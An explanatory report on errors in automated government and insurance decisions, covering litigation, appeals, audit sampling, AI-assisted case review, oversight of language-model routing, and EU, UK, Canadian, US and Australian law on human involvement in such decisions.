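No court has decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) calls the case a "putative class action", meaning the plaintiffs want to represent other patients but the judge has not yet allowed it. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the rest of the case depends on whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over internal records about whether it had designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

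The inspector general's figures are relevant but don't prove the allegation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, also a defendant, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the review, and insurers overturned 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. Because that rate covers only appealed denials, it can't establish that 90 percent of all denials were wrong. It is also unclear from the review's summary which denials, if any, involved nH Predict.

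The alleged motive matters whatever the court decides. If an insurer saves money on each wrongful denial that stands and loses only administrative costs on each one it reverses, a low appeal rate makes careless denials profitable. Suppose a denied stay would have cost the insurer $10,000 and an appeal costs it $500. If 100 of 1,000 wrongful denials are appealed and 90 are reversed, the insurer keeps $9.1 million from the 910 that stand and spends $50,000 on appeals. Reversals are a weak deterrent unless a regulator also penalises the initial error.

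### Who appeals, and why others do not

In a 1980 article, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps in the emergence of a dispute: naming, blaming and claiming. A person has to recognise that something has harmed her, hold someone else responsible, and then ask for a remedy. People can drop out at any step. Automated decisions make the first two harder, because a wrong number looks like a fact and there may be no official to hold responsible.

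*The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), by Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday, examines why some homeless people in England did not seek a review after councils refused them housing help. Some hadn't understood that they could ask for one, even though the council had told them in writing. Others doubted that the council would change its mind, believed that the rules left it no choice, or were worn out. A clearer letter would help the first group but do little for the rest.

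Many people who dispute a PIP decision stop partway. DWP changed the award in 16 percent of the completed reconsiderations of first decisions, and 34 percent of those reconsiderations led to an appeal. Even if every appeal came from someone whose award hadn't changed, about 60 percent of that group didn't appeal. Some must have accepted the explanation, but they had all disagreed strongly enough to ask for a reconsideration, and two-thirds of the people who reached a hearing won.

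Medicare Advantage removes one of these obstacles. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal, and that it may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials than Medicaid insurers. Medicaid insurers, which face no automatic review, reversed 47 percent in 2025. The rule doesn't help patients who never file a first appeal.

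Whether people appeal also depends on who can help them. Doctors and hospitals can appeal for Medicare Advantage patients and have staff who know the process, whereas a benefits claimant may have no adviser. Even within Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9 percent at CVS Health. A difference that large is hard to explain by the merits of the cases alone.

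Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, suggest how people's choice of which denials to appeal can distort success rates. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 percent of denials and won 63.9 percent of the appeals. The higher success rate for equipment may mean that only people with very strong cases appealed, or that the original decisions were worse, but we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

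### Does a human in the process make it seem fairer?

How people judge the decision-maker may affect whether they contest a result. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using a system that Amsterdam proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then gave 223 participants scenarios in which a city decided with software alone or with software and an official together. The scenarios also differed in whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public.

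Participants thought an official and software together were more capable and better disposed towards them than software alone. In an exploratory analysis, they also rated the combination higher on integrity. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity higher tended to consider the process fairer. The type of software made no clear difference on its own.

Earlier experiments had less consistent results. Yurrita and colleagues cite two, one of them their own, that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software with a human supervisor. In those studies, the human oversaw the algorithm's decisions, or only its uncertain ones. In an experiment by Nagtegaal, the human weighed the algorithm's advice, which could make simple decisions seem fairer. Complex decisions seemed fairer only when participants could compare the arrangements side by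 side.

People may therefore care what the official does, not just whether one is involved. But none of these experiments measured whether human intervention corrected errors. Participants judged imagined cases and had no rent or medical care at stake. If an official makes a process seem fair without examining the evidence, some wrongly refused people may decide not to appeal. The agency would then receive fewer complaints while making just as many mistakes.

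### Winning a case and leaving the rule in place

A successful appeal may change nothing for anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, heard several challenges to Robodebt debts. He ruled that averaged income could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department could not make the claimant disprove the debt. Other tribunal members also rejected debts based on averaged income.

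These rulings addressed the basis of the scheme, but each one decided only the case before it. The tribunal made decisions in place of the department and, unlike a court, could not set a binding precedent. It also did not publish its first-level social security decisions, so claimants could not cite rulings that other people had won. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its decisions, but it did not. Each time the department accepted a loss, it gave up only the debt in dispute, and it went on averaging other people's income for more than two years after Carney's first ruling.

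In Australian aged care, neither an internal reviewer nor the Administrative Review Tribunal can set a person's funding level, Chaney writes in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*. They can only order another assessment, after which the same system sets the level again. Chaney is campaigning to change the law and her article doesn't cite the legislation, but her account fits the Ombudsman's finding that assessors had no authority to replace the algorithm's result.

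A new assessment can still help if the first one contained errors. If the first assessor recorded one fall instead of six, correcting the answer may produce a higher level, which could explain some of the 132 decisions that reviewers changed or set aside. But if every answer was right and the algorithm gives too little weight to a condition that comes and goes, a new assessment will give the same result. In such a review, the reviewer can correct the data but not the algorithm, even when convinced that the algorithm is wrong.

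Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026 that would let humans override automated decisions and would create a public register of the systems that make them. The government is unlikely to support it because it is preparing its own rules.

### Making one appeal count for others

Publication is the simplest remedy. A tribunal can remove names and publish any ruling that rejects an agency's method or its reading of the law. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended creating a way to publish such rulings from first-level social security decisions. Advisers could then find arguments that had worked, and journalists or members of parliament could notice repeated rulings against the same calculation.

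Published tribunal decisions leave out appeals that end before a hearing. The UK Department for Work and Pensions conceded 19 percent of appeals against first Personal Independence Payment decisions, and 45 percent of those against award reviews, before a tribunal heard them. Claimants get their money sooner, but no tribunal explains what was wrong with the decision. An agency that concedes a case should record why, in enough detail to find similar cases.

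Agencies may also ignore a ruling. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration refused to apply some federal appeals court rulings on disability benefits to anyone except the people who had won them, a practice lawyers call nonacquiescence. Two people in the same state with the same condition could get different results because only one could afford to go to court. The agency now publishes notices explaining how it will apply certain appeals court rulings that conflict with its own policy.

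A legal duty could be stricter, requiring an agency that loses on a point affecting other people to either appeal or apply the ruling to all similar cases within, say, 60 days. The strongest objection is that one tribunal member can be wrong, and a mistaken ruling would then affect as many people as a faulty program. The agency's right to appeal addresses much of this objection, provided that the higher body decides quickly and the agency stops collecting disputed debts in the meantime.

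Group claims let one court decide for many people, including some who would never have sued alone. They brought Robodebt claimants far more money than separate appeals could have. But group claims are slow, and deadlines can exclude most of the victims, as happened in Michigan. In the nH Predict case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, two and a half years after the families sued. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could amend its defence, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

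Automatically reopening every decision that used a faulty rule would reach the most people. Suppose a coding mistake causes an agency to wrongly refuse 2,000 people, 10 percent of them appeal, and 70 percent of those win. Appeals correct 140 cases. If the agency then searches its records for other decisions that used the rule, and finds and corrects 95 percent of the remaining 1,860, that fixes another 1,767. The share corrected rises from 7 percent to about 95 percent.

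To reopen similar cases after a successful appeal, the agency must have kept the data behind each decision and a record of which version of the program made it. Some corrections also need information that only the claimant has. For example, the Australian government could find the Robodebt debts calculated from averaged income in its records, but not the missing payslips. Reopening cases should not leave anyone worse off, or people will fear a neighbour's successful appeal.

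Since reopening cases usually costs the agency money, someone outside the agency should be able to order it. A tribunal might do so after overturning several decisions for the same reason. This would not help a woman whose assessor misjudged her pain, because searching the records would not reveal the mistake. A tribunal also can't order cases reopened until somebody has appealed and won, and a fault that mainly affects people who don't appeal may never reach a tribunal.

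## How can an agency find errors that nobody reports?

Appeals mostly reveal errors in the cases of people who had the energy and advice to challenge a decision. A quality audit can find errors that nobody appealed, but how many it finds depends on which decisions the auditors choose to review and what they count as an error.

### What a random sample can find

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of decisions. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is free of the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* decisions in a sample are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

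1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 percent of decisions and auditors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected decision. The size of the caseload hardly matters, so 300 cases work about as well for 2 million decisions as for 20,000. To find the sample size that gives the same 95 percent chance for other faults, auditors can divide 3 by the error rate. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases.

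If auditors check 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. But in an agency that makes a million decisions a year, a 1 percent error rate would still mean 10,000 wrong decisions a year.

A single wrong decision among 300 also looks like a one-off mistake. Seeing the fault at least twice might make someone suspect a pattern, but the chance of that is only about 80 percent.

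The formula assumes that auditors recognise the fault when they see it. If they miss it half the time, the chance of finding it falls from 95 to 78 percent. An auditor who recalculates payments using the software's own rules will never notice that the rules misstate the law. Such an auditor could have approved Services Australia's payment cancellations, which were unlawful because no official had considered the cases.

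### Faults in small groups

Suppose 1 percent of claimants are foster carers, and the software miscounts the allowances of one foster carer in five. The fault affects 0.2 percent of all decisions. If auditors draw 300 cases at random from all claimants, they will get about three foster carers and have a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong decision. They would need about 1,500 cases to raise that chance to 95 percent. If they instead drew 15 cases at random from a list of foster carers, they would have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one.

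An agency can look for unreported errors by auditing a stratified random sample of its cases. Auditors divide the caseload into groups and sample at random within each, taking more cases from groups where they suspect trouble. To estimate the overall error rate, they then weight each group by its share of the caseload. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises on administrative procedure, recommends combining a representative view of errors with closer study of particular sources.

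They also warn that officials may take more care over cases they expect auditors to check and less over the rest. An agency can sample a group such as foster carers separately only if someone thinks of that group. Sensible candidates include people affected by a new rule, people whose income changes every month, and cases that depend on another agency's data.

### Why an agency also needs risk-based selection

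In risk-based selection, auditors check the decisions that seem most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Auditors who check 1,000 at random will find about 50 errors, while auditors who use a good risk score to choose the 1,000 might find 200. The risk score is better if the aim is to correct as many mistakes as possible with limited staff.

But the other 300 errors are among 9,000 decisions that nobody checks, and the agency can't estimate their number from the cases it selected. A statistical risk score is also based on errors that earlier audits found. If auditors have never looked for a certain kind of error, the score will rank it low and they will keep missing it. An agency needs random samples to discover such errors and measure how many remain.

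DWP, the British benefits department, has had this problem with advances of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people. It uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. It estimated total fraud in advances in 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million. According to a summary of the letter by Beyond the Vote (2026), the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to narrow that range. It therefore can't tell whether the model finds most of the fraud or very little of it.

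### Quality control in American food assistance

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the random audit used in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the household never mentioned.

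Reviewers ignore differences below a threshold, which was $56 in the 2024 financial year. For each larger error, they record where in the case it occurred and what caused it. Programming mistakes and faulty mass updates have their own codes, which helps a state distinguish a caseworker's typing error from a software fault.

The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state pays out $100 million, overpaying some households by a total of $5 million and underpaying others by $2 million, its error rate is 7 percent, even though its net overspending is only 3 percent.

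Under a federal law passed in 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay at least 5 percent of the cost of benefits from October 2027. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so they have a strong reason to get payments right.

But the rate covers only households that receive benefits. Wrongly refusing a family does not raise it, and a state could lower its rate by refusing people with complicated incomes, whose payments are easy to miscalculate. Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. An agency that rewards accuracy should audit refusals as carefully as payments.

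### Could AI tell reviewers where to look?

Some states have an experienced official check selected cases before payment. Many already use risk scores to choose cases for review, but a reviewer can't tell from a score what might be wrong. Chohlas-Wood simulated an alternative in which a language model reads the whole file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wages a caseworker entered.

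The simulation did not run a language model. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors recorded in 2024, decided which types a model could in principle detect, and assumed that it would flag 80 percent of the errors of those types. He also assumed that 80 percent of flags would be real errors, that checking a flag would take five minutes, and that reviewers would correct 80 percent of the real errors they checked. Of 1,000 detectable errors, the model would flag 800 and reviewers would correct 640. The model would miss an undisclosed job because the file contains no sign of it.

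For review based on risk scores alone, he assumed that checking one part of a case, such as earned income, would take 10 minutes and correct any errors there half the time. He then compared the two methods with a combination in which reviewers first check flags in order of case risk, then search high-risk cases without flags.

Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above the 6 percent threshold. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone could get below the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

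Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions, under which a reviewer can check 12 flags in an hour and correct between seven and eight errors. Without flags, she can check six parts of a case in an hour and correct errors in at most three, even if all six contain one. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that ordinary checks succeeded 80 percent of the time, the cost ratio fell from seven to 2.8.

The assumed time for ordinary checks may also be too long. The simulation allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, but experienced staff in a case study he cites checked both in less than five. When he halved the assumed time, the ratio fell from seven to 3.5. The staff in the case study may have found fewer errors because they worked faster, but the comparison suggests that seven is too high.

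Chohlas-Wood tested many other assumptions, and the combination remained cheaper in most places, but he did not vary the share of flags that were real. If that share were 40 percent, a reviewer would correct about four errors an hour instead of nearly eight. False flags could also delay payments or lead officials to demand more documents from applicants, and the simulation measures neither effect. The simulation gives states a good reason to run a pilot, but it provides no evidence that a language model can do the job.

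The US Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). Such a tool can screen every decision, but only for the types of error its designers included.

### The Universal Credit review trial

DWP is also testing a machine learning model to choose which Universal Credit claims should receive a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check that a claimant's payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision. The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the whole review programme, so it isn't evidence about the new model.

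The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. The other 79 percent put claimants through questions and stress without finding a mistake. The 21 percent figure doesn't measure the model's performance.

To judge whether 21 percent is a good result, we would need to know how often the same review finds errors in randomly chosen claims. We can't use the official rate of fraud and error in Universal Credit, which Sir Peter Schofield gave as 9.7 percent when he ran DWP, because it is a share of spending, not of claims. DWP could get a comparable figure by including some random claims in the trial. If the model's selections contained errors no more often than the random claims, DWP would have no reason to use the model.

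The same letter from Schofield shows why such measurement matters. In it, he corrected his earlier statement to MPs that the reviews delivered a return of seven to one. That figure was the return the department had initially expected.

The dispute over transparency is partly about fraud. DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential, and it gave a similar reason for not publishing its trials on advances, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact criteria secret, since a fraudster could use them to avoid selection.

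The risk of helping fraudsters is a much weaker argument for withholding results. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Suppose reviews found errors in 12 percent of the disabled claimants a model selected and 25 percent of the others. Those figures would give fraudsters little help, but they would suggest that the model was selecting disabled people on weaker grounds. More sensitive material could be shared confidentially. The Stack reports that MPs asked the department to share its fairness assessment "in confidence if necessary".

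The department also has to look for its own errors. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* found that its work on root causes had concentrated on claimants' mistakes. Meanwhile, underpayments caused by official error rose to £1.2 billion in 2024–25. Flawed guidance had also led DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, and it expects to take about two years to review 200,000 cases and find everyone affected. A model that selects suspicious claimants is unlikely to reveal that the guidance is wrong, however well it selects them.

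### Why quality review failed at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For more than a decade, it had a team of full-time lawyers review a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge so that she could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Because cases were selected for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) could therefore treat the programme as an experiment in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. Using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, they found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above the Board sent cases back.

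Even the cases the lawyers had reviewed did no better, so the small sample does not explain this result. If judges took more care over every draft because the lawyers might select it, the comparison would not have shown this. But the court was still sending back so many decisions that any such effect can't have been large enough to solve the problem.

According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board told Congress and the public that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. Yet the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after the reviewers had passed them as free of error. Even if veterans appealed only the weaker decisions, the Board's lawyers and the court clearly had very different ideas of what counted as an error.

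The lawyers read the full drafts but applied a very lenient standard. Ho and colleagues trace this leniency to the programme's conflicting aims. Every error the lawyers recorded helped a veteran but lowered the accuracy rate, which the Board used to demonstrate its performance. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, said that his staff had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". If experienced lawyers reading full drafts had so little effect, an audit that only checks for missing signatures and forms is unlikely to do better.

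Several of these problems remained in 2023, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a report to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Reviewers still counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and judges could ignore the feedback. The Board was checking about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate its annual accuracy rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Checking more drafts would have made that estimate more precise, but reviewers would still have applied the same lenient standard.

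The court was sending back about 80 percent of the decisions that reached it, often because the Board had not properly explained its findings. Board officials told Curda's team that they had not fully analysed the causes.

An agency can test its auditing standard by comparing decisions its auditors passed with decisions they did not review. If appeals succeed equally often in both groups, the auditors are probably missing important errors. The agency can also have two auditors judge the same decisions separately to see whether they agree on what counts as an error. Someone whose budget or reputation does not depend on the result should publish the error rate.

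### Overrides, complaints and reversals

Between audits, agencies can also look for errors by tracking how often officials override an algorithm's decisions. Suppose officials have overridden about 2 percent of its refusals for three years, and the rate rises to 9 percent in the month after a software update. The agency doesn't yet know which overrides are right, but it should examine the update. It should also investigate a fall almost to zero, because officials may have stopped checking. The agency should break the figures down by office, type of case and software version, since an overall average can hide a sharp change in one of them.

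Complaints are more useful if staff group them by cause. Twelve complaints at 12 offices may look unrelated, but if staff record which rule and data source each decision used, they may find that all 12 people worked for the same employer, whose payroll data arrived in the wrong format. Staff may also notice a fault before claimants do, but this helps the agency only if staff feel able to report it.

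Reversals on appeal can also reveal recurring errors. In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues say the Social Security Administration had learned by the early 2000s that cases kept being sent back on appeal for much the same reasons, and that judges had not changed their behaviour much. Later quality reviews showed that some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy, which the agency then clarified.

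Another warning sign is that officials decide similar cases very differently. One Social Security judge granted 89 percent of claims, while another in the same office granted 19 percent. Claimants' chances depended too much on which judge they got, though the figures alone can't show which judge was closer to the law.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

Override rates describe only the cases that officials see. When software sends uncertain cases to a person and decides the rest, which cases it sends can matter more than its average accuracy.

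Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, demonstrates this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. She had it sort 1,200 questions from members of parliament to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up that differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first. She then compared its answers with those of human coders.

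The versions agreed with the human coders on between 68.2 and 70.3 percent of questions, but the label depended on the version for 24.3 percent of questions. An agency that looked only at the agreement rates might not notice that its choice of version mattered.

Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each version, sending an answer to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule would have sent 41 percent of answers to a reviewer under one version and 0.9 percent under another.

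Out of 1,000 answers, about 304 would differ from the human coders' answers under the standard version. The rule would send 360 answers to a reviewer, including about 200 of those 304. Under a version that asked the model to reason step by step, about 315 answers would differ, but the rule would send only nine answers to a reviewer, and about 310 of those 315 would go unreviewed.

Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point before its final answer, so it might not reflect confidence in that answer. The task also did not involve benefits, and the human coders could be wrong. But an agency could easily make the same mistake, and it wouldn't show up in the average accuracy. To detect it, auditors should take a separate random sample of the cases that the software did not send to anyone for review.

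Average accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the system. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the standard version's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although none of its answers had changed. An agency that leaves difficult cases out of its test can overstate its system's accuracy in the same way.

### Planted test cases

An agency can test the whole process by planting invented cases among real ones. Each contains a known fault, such as a wage counted twice, and nothing identifies it as a test to the software or the reviewers. Yorke reports that the British government's guidance on testing AI recommends related checks, including whether systems hand cases over to people when they should and whether overrides work.

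Suppose the agency plants 200 faulty cases. The software sends 120 to officials, who notice the fault in 90, and 80 corrections reach the final decision, or 40 percent of the planted faults. Most of the uncorrected cases never reached an official, so changing the rule that selects cases for review would do more good than training the officials.

The agency has to stop invented cases from triggering real payments and keep them out of its statistics. As in a test of reviewers alone, some of the invented cases should be correct. Staff should know that these tests take place, but not which cases are invented.

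Planted cases can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, and the people who write them may share the designers' mistakes. A Robodebt official who believed that income averaging was lawful would have marked an averaged debt as the correct answer. To find the error, auditors would have had to select real debts at random, obtain the payslips, and check each debt against the law.

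## What does the law require, and who approves a system before it is used?

Quality audits, like human review and appeals, begin after the software has started to affect people. Robodebt was unlawful from its first day, so the best time to stop it was before it produced any debts. Few governments let anyone outside the agency stop a system before it is used. Most have relied on the simpler rule that a person must take some part in the decision.

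### What lawmakers ask of the human

For his 2022 article, Green collected 41 documents about the human role in government algorithms and grouped them by what they required of the human. The documents were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk scores.

Twenty of the laws and bills restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Twelve of these also gave people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. The restrictions don't apply when an official makes the final decision, as is usual in criminal courts and child protection. Where software does decide alone, the agency can avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". Like an appeal, the right to human review only helps people who know about the decision and ask for a review.

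Another fourteen documents say that officials must keep their discretion. Allegheny County, for example, defends its child-welfare score on the grounds that supervisors are free to ignore it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts re-arrest, as long as they used their own judgement in sentencing. These documents allow officials to depart from a score but do not show whether doing so improves decisions.

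The Wisconsin court also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to justify a longer prison term.

The remaining seven documents, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, called for "meaningful" human input. Between them, they stated that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, should understand how it works, and should consider other information. None gave a standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement counted as meaningful. A reviewer ought to agree with an accurate system nearly all the time, so constant agreement is a poor test of whether the human is a formality, although some guidance treats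 it as a sign of this.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when the person explicitly consents, when they are necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most in public services. A government that wants software to decide benefit claims can pass a law allowing it, so Article 22 restrains agencies more than legislatures.

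In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union widened the definition of an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have counted as having made no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

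The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that one public body supplies to another. An official's signature might not take the case outside Article 22 if officials nearly always followed the score. The Court did not specify how much influence counts as strong, so an agency in a dispute would need good records of when its officials departed from the score.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell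 people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency sends the assessment to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's permission to use the system, and it doesn't have to run an experiment to find out whether its overseers catch mistakes. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them.

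Agencies don't yet have to do most of this. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many claimants sooner. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

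Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The decision trees in MiDAS are probably such rules too. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the technology, so it doesn't have this gap.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally use software alone to make significant decisions. It must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, including decisions on many disability claims.

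A decision now counts as solely automated in Britain if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Green found this term mostly in guidance, but it is now in a statute, still without a full definition. Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets software decide without an official at impact Levels I and II but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A system's level depends on its risk score in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A score of up to 25 percent of the maximum means Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

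The department also earns points for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data. If it earns at least 80 percent of those points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 percent. A system that scores 55 percent, which is Level III, would drop to about 47 percent, which is Level II, and an official would no longer have to make the final decision. It makes sense to reward precautions, but here the department's own answers would have removed that requirement.

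In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact in writing, monitor it, and train the staff who oversee it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must justify the waiver in writing.

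The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but the states run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, so Michigan could have launched MiDAS without breaching the memorandum. Canada's directive has a similar limit, since the provinces run most social assistance. Canada still comes closest to requiring outside approval, because the April 2023 version of its directive sent Level IV systems to the Treasury Board for approval.

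### Australia's disability scheme

In 2026 Australia promised tighter rules for all agencies but gave one of them much more freedom to automate. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August, Parliament passed a bill to control the scheme's costs, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026).

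The new law allows computer systems to make an "evaluative determination". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the explanatory memorandum defines this as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The definition includes forming a state of mind because many statutes grant a power only if the decision-maker is "satisfied" of something, and it would otherwise be doubtful whether software could meet that condition.

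The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want a new law, says that software needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. An agency should consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for power to automate judgements, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees will check whether the software would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

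The law must also name a person, usually a minister or senior official, who is ultimately responsible for the software's decisions. Drafters typically treat each decision as that person's own. This gives a court someone to hold to account, but that person may never see the case.

Ministers described the NDIS power as narrower than the law makes it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) refers to "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". In a June article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher argued that the bill would also let software decide what support a person needs and whether she gets funding. They did not object to automating routine claims with clear criteria, and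 thought the bill should have been limited to those.

Santow and Sacher were also concerned about review. A more senior officer normally reviews important NDIS decisions when a participant objects. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this review with a power for the head of the National Disability Insurance Agency to step in when he or she sees fit. Santow and Sacher noted that ministers have similar powers in immigration but use them only in highly exceptional cases.

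They wrote before Parliament amended the bill. In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements on the agency's website at least seven days before they start. A week gives a disability organisation time to read a description, but hardly enough to test the system or organise a legal challenge. The agency also has no stated duty to answer objections. The department's summary of the August amendments lists nothing further on automation.

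The August changes improved the rules on debts. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, and give them 28 days to respond. If it then decides to recover the money, it must explain how it reached that decision. Participants who have not kept records in the required format can offer other evidence. But the NDIS also warns participants that they may have to repay funding if they can't show they used it correctly, so a missing receipt can still count against them, as it did in the Dutch childcare scandal.

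An independent reviewer will examine the law in 2029. The reviewer must consider people's access to the scheme and their rights to appeal, but the published list of topics doesn't mention automation. From January 2028, decisions about access will depend on a standardised assessment of what each person can do, which will make them easier to automate. If the agency chooses to automate these decisions, software may be making them for a year or more before the review.

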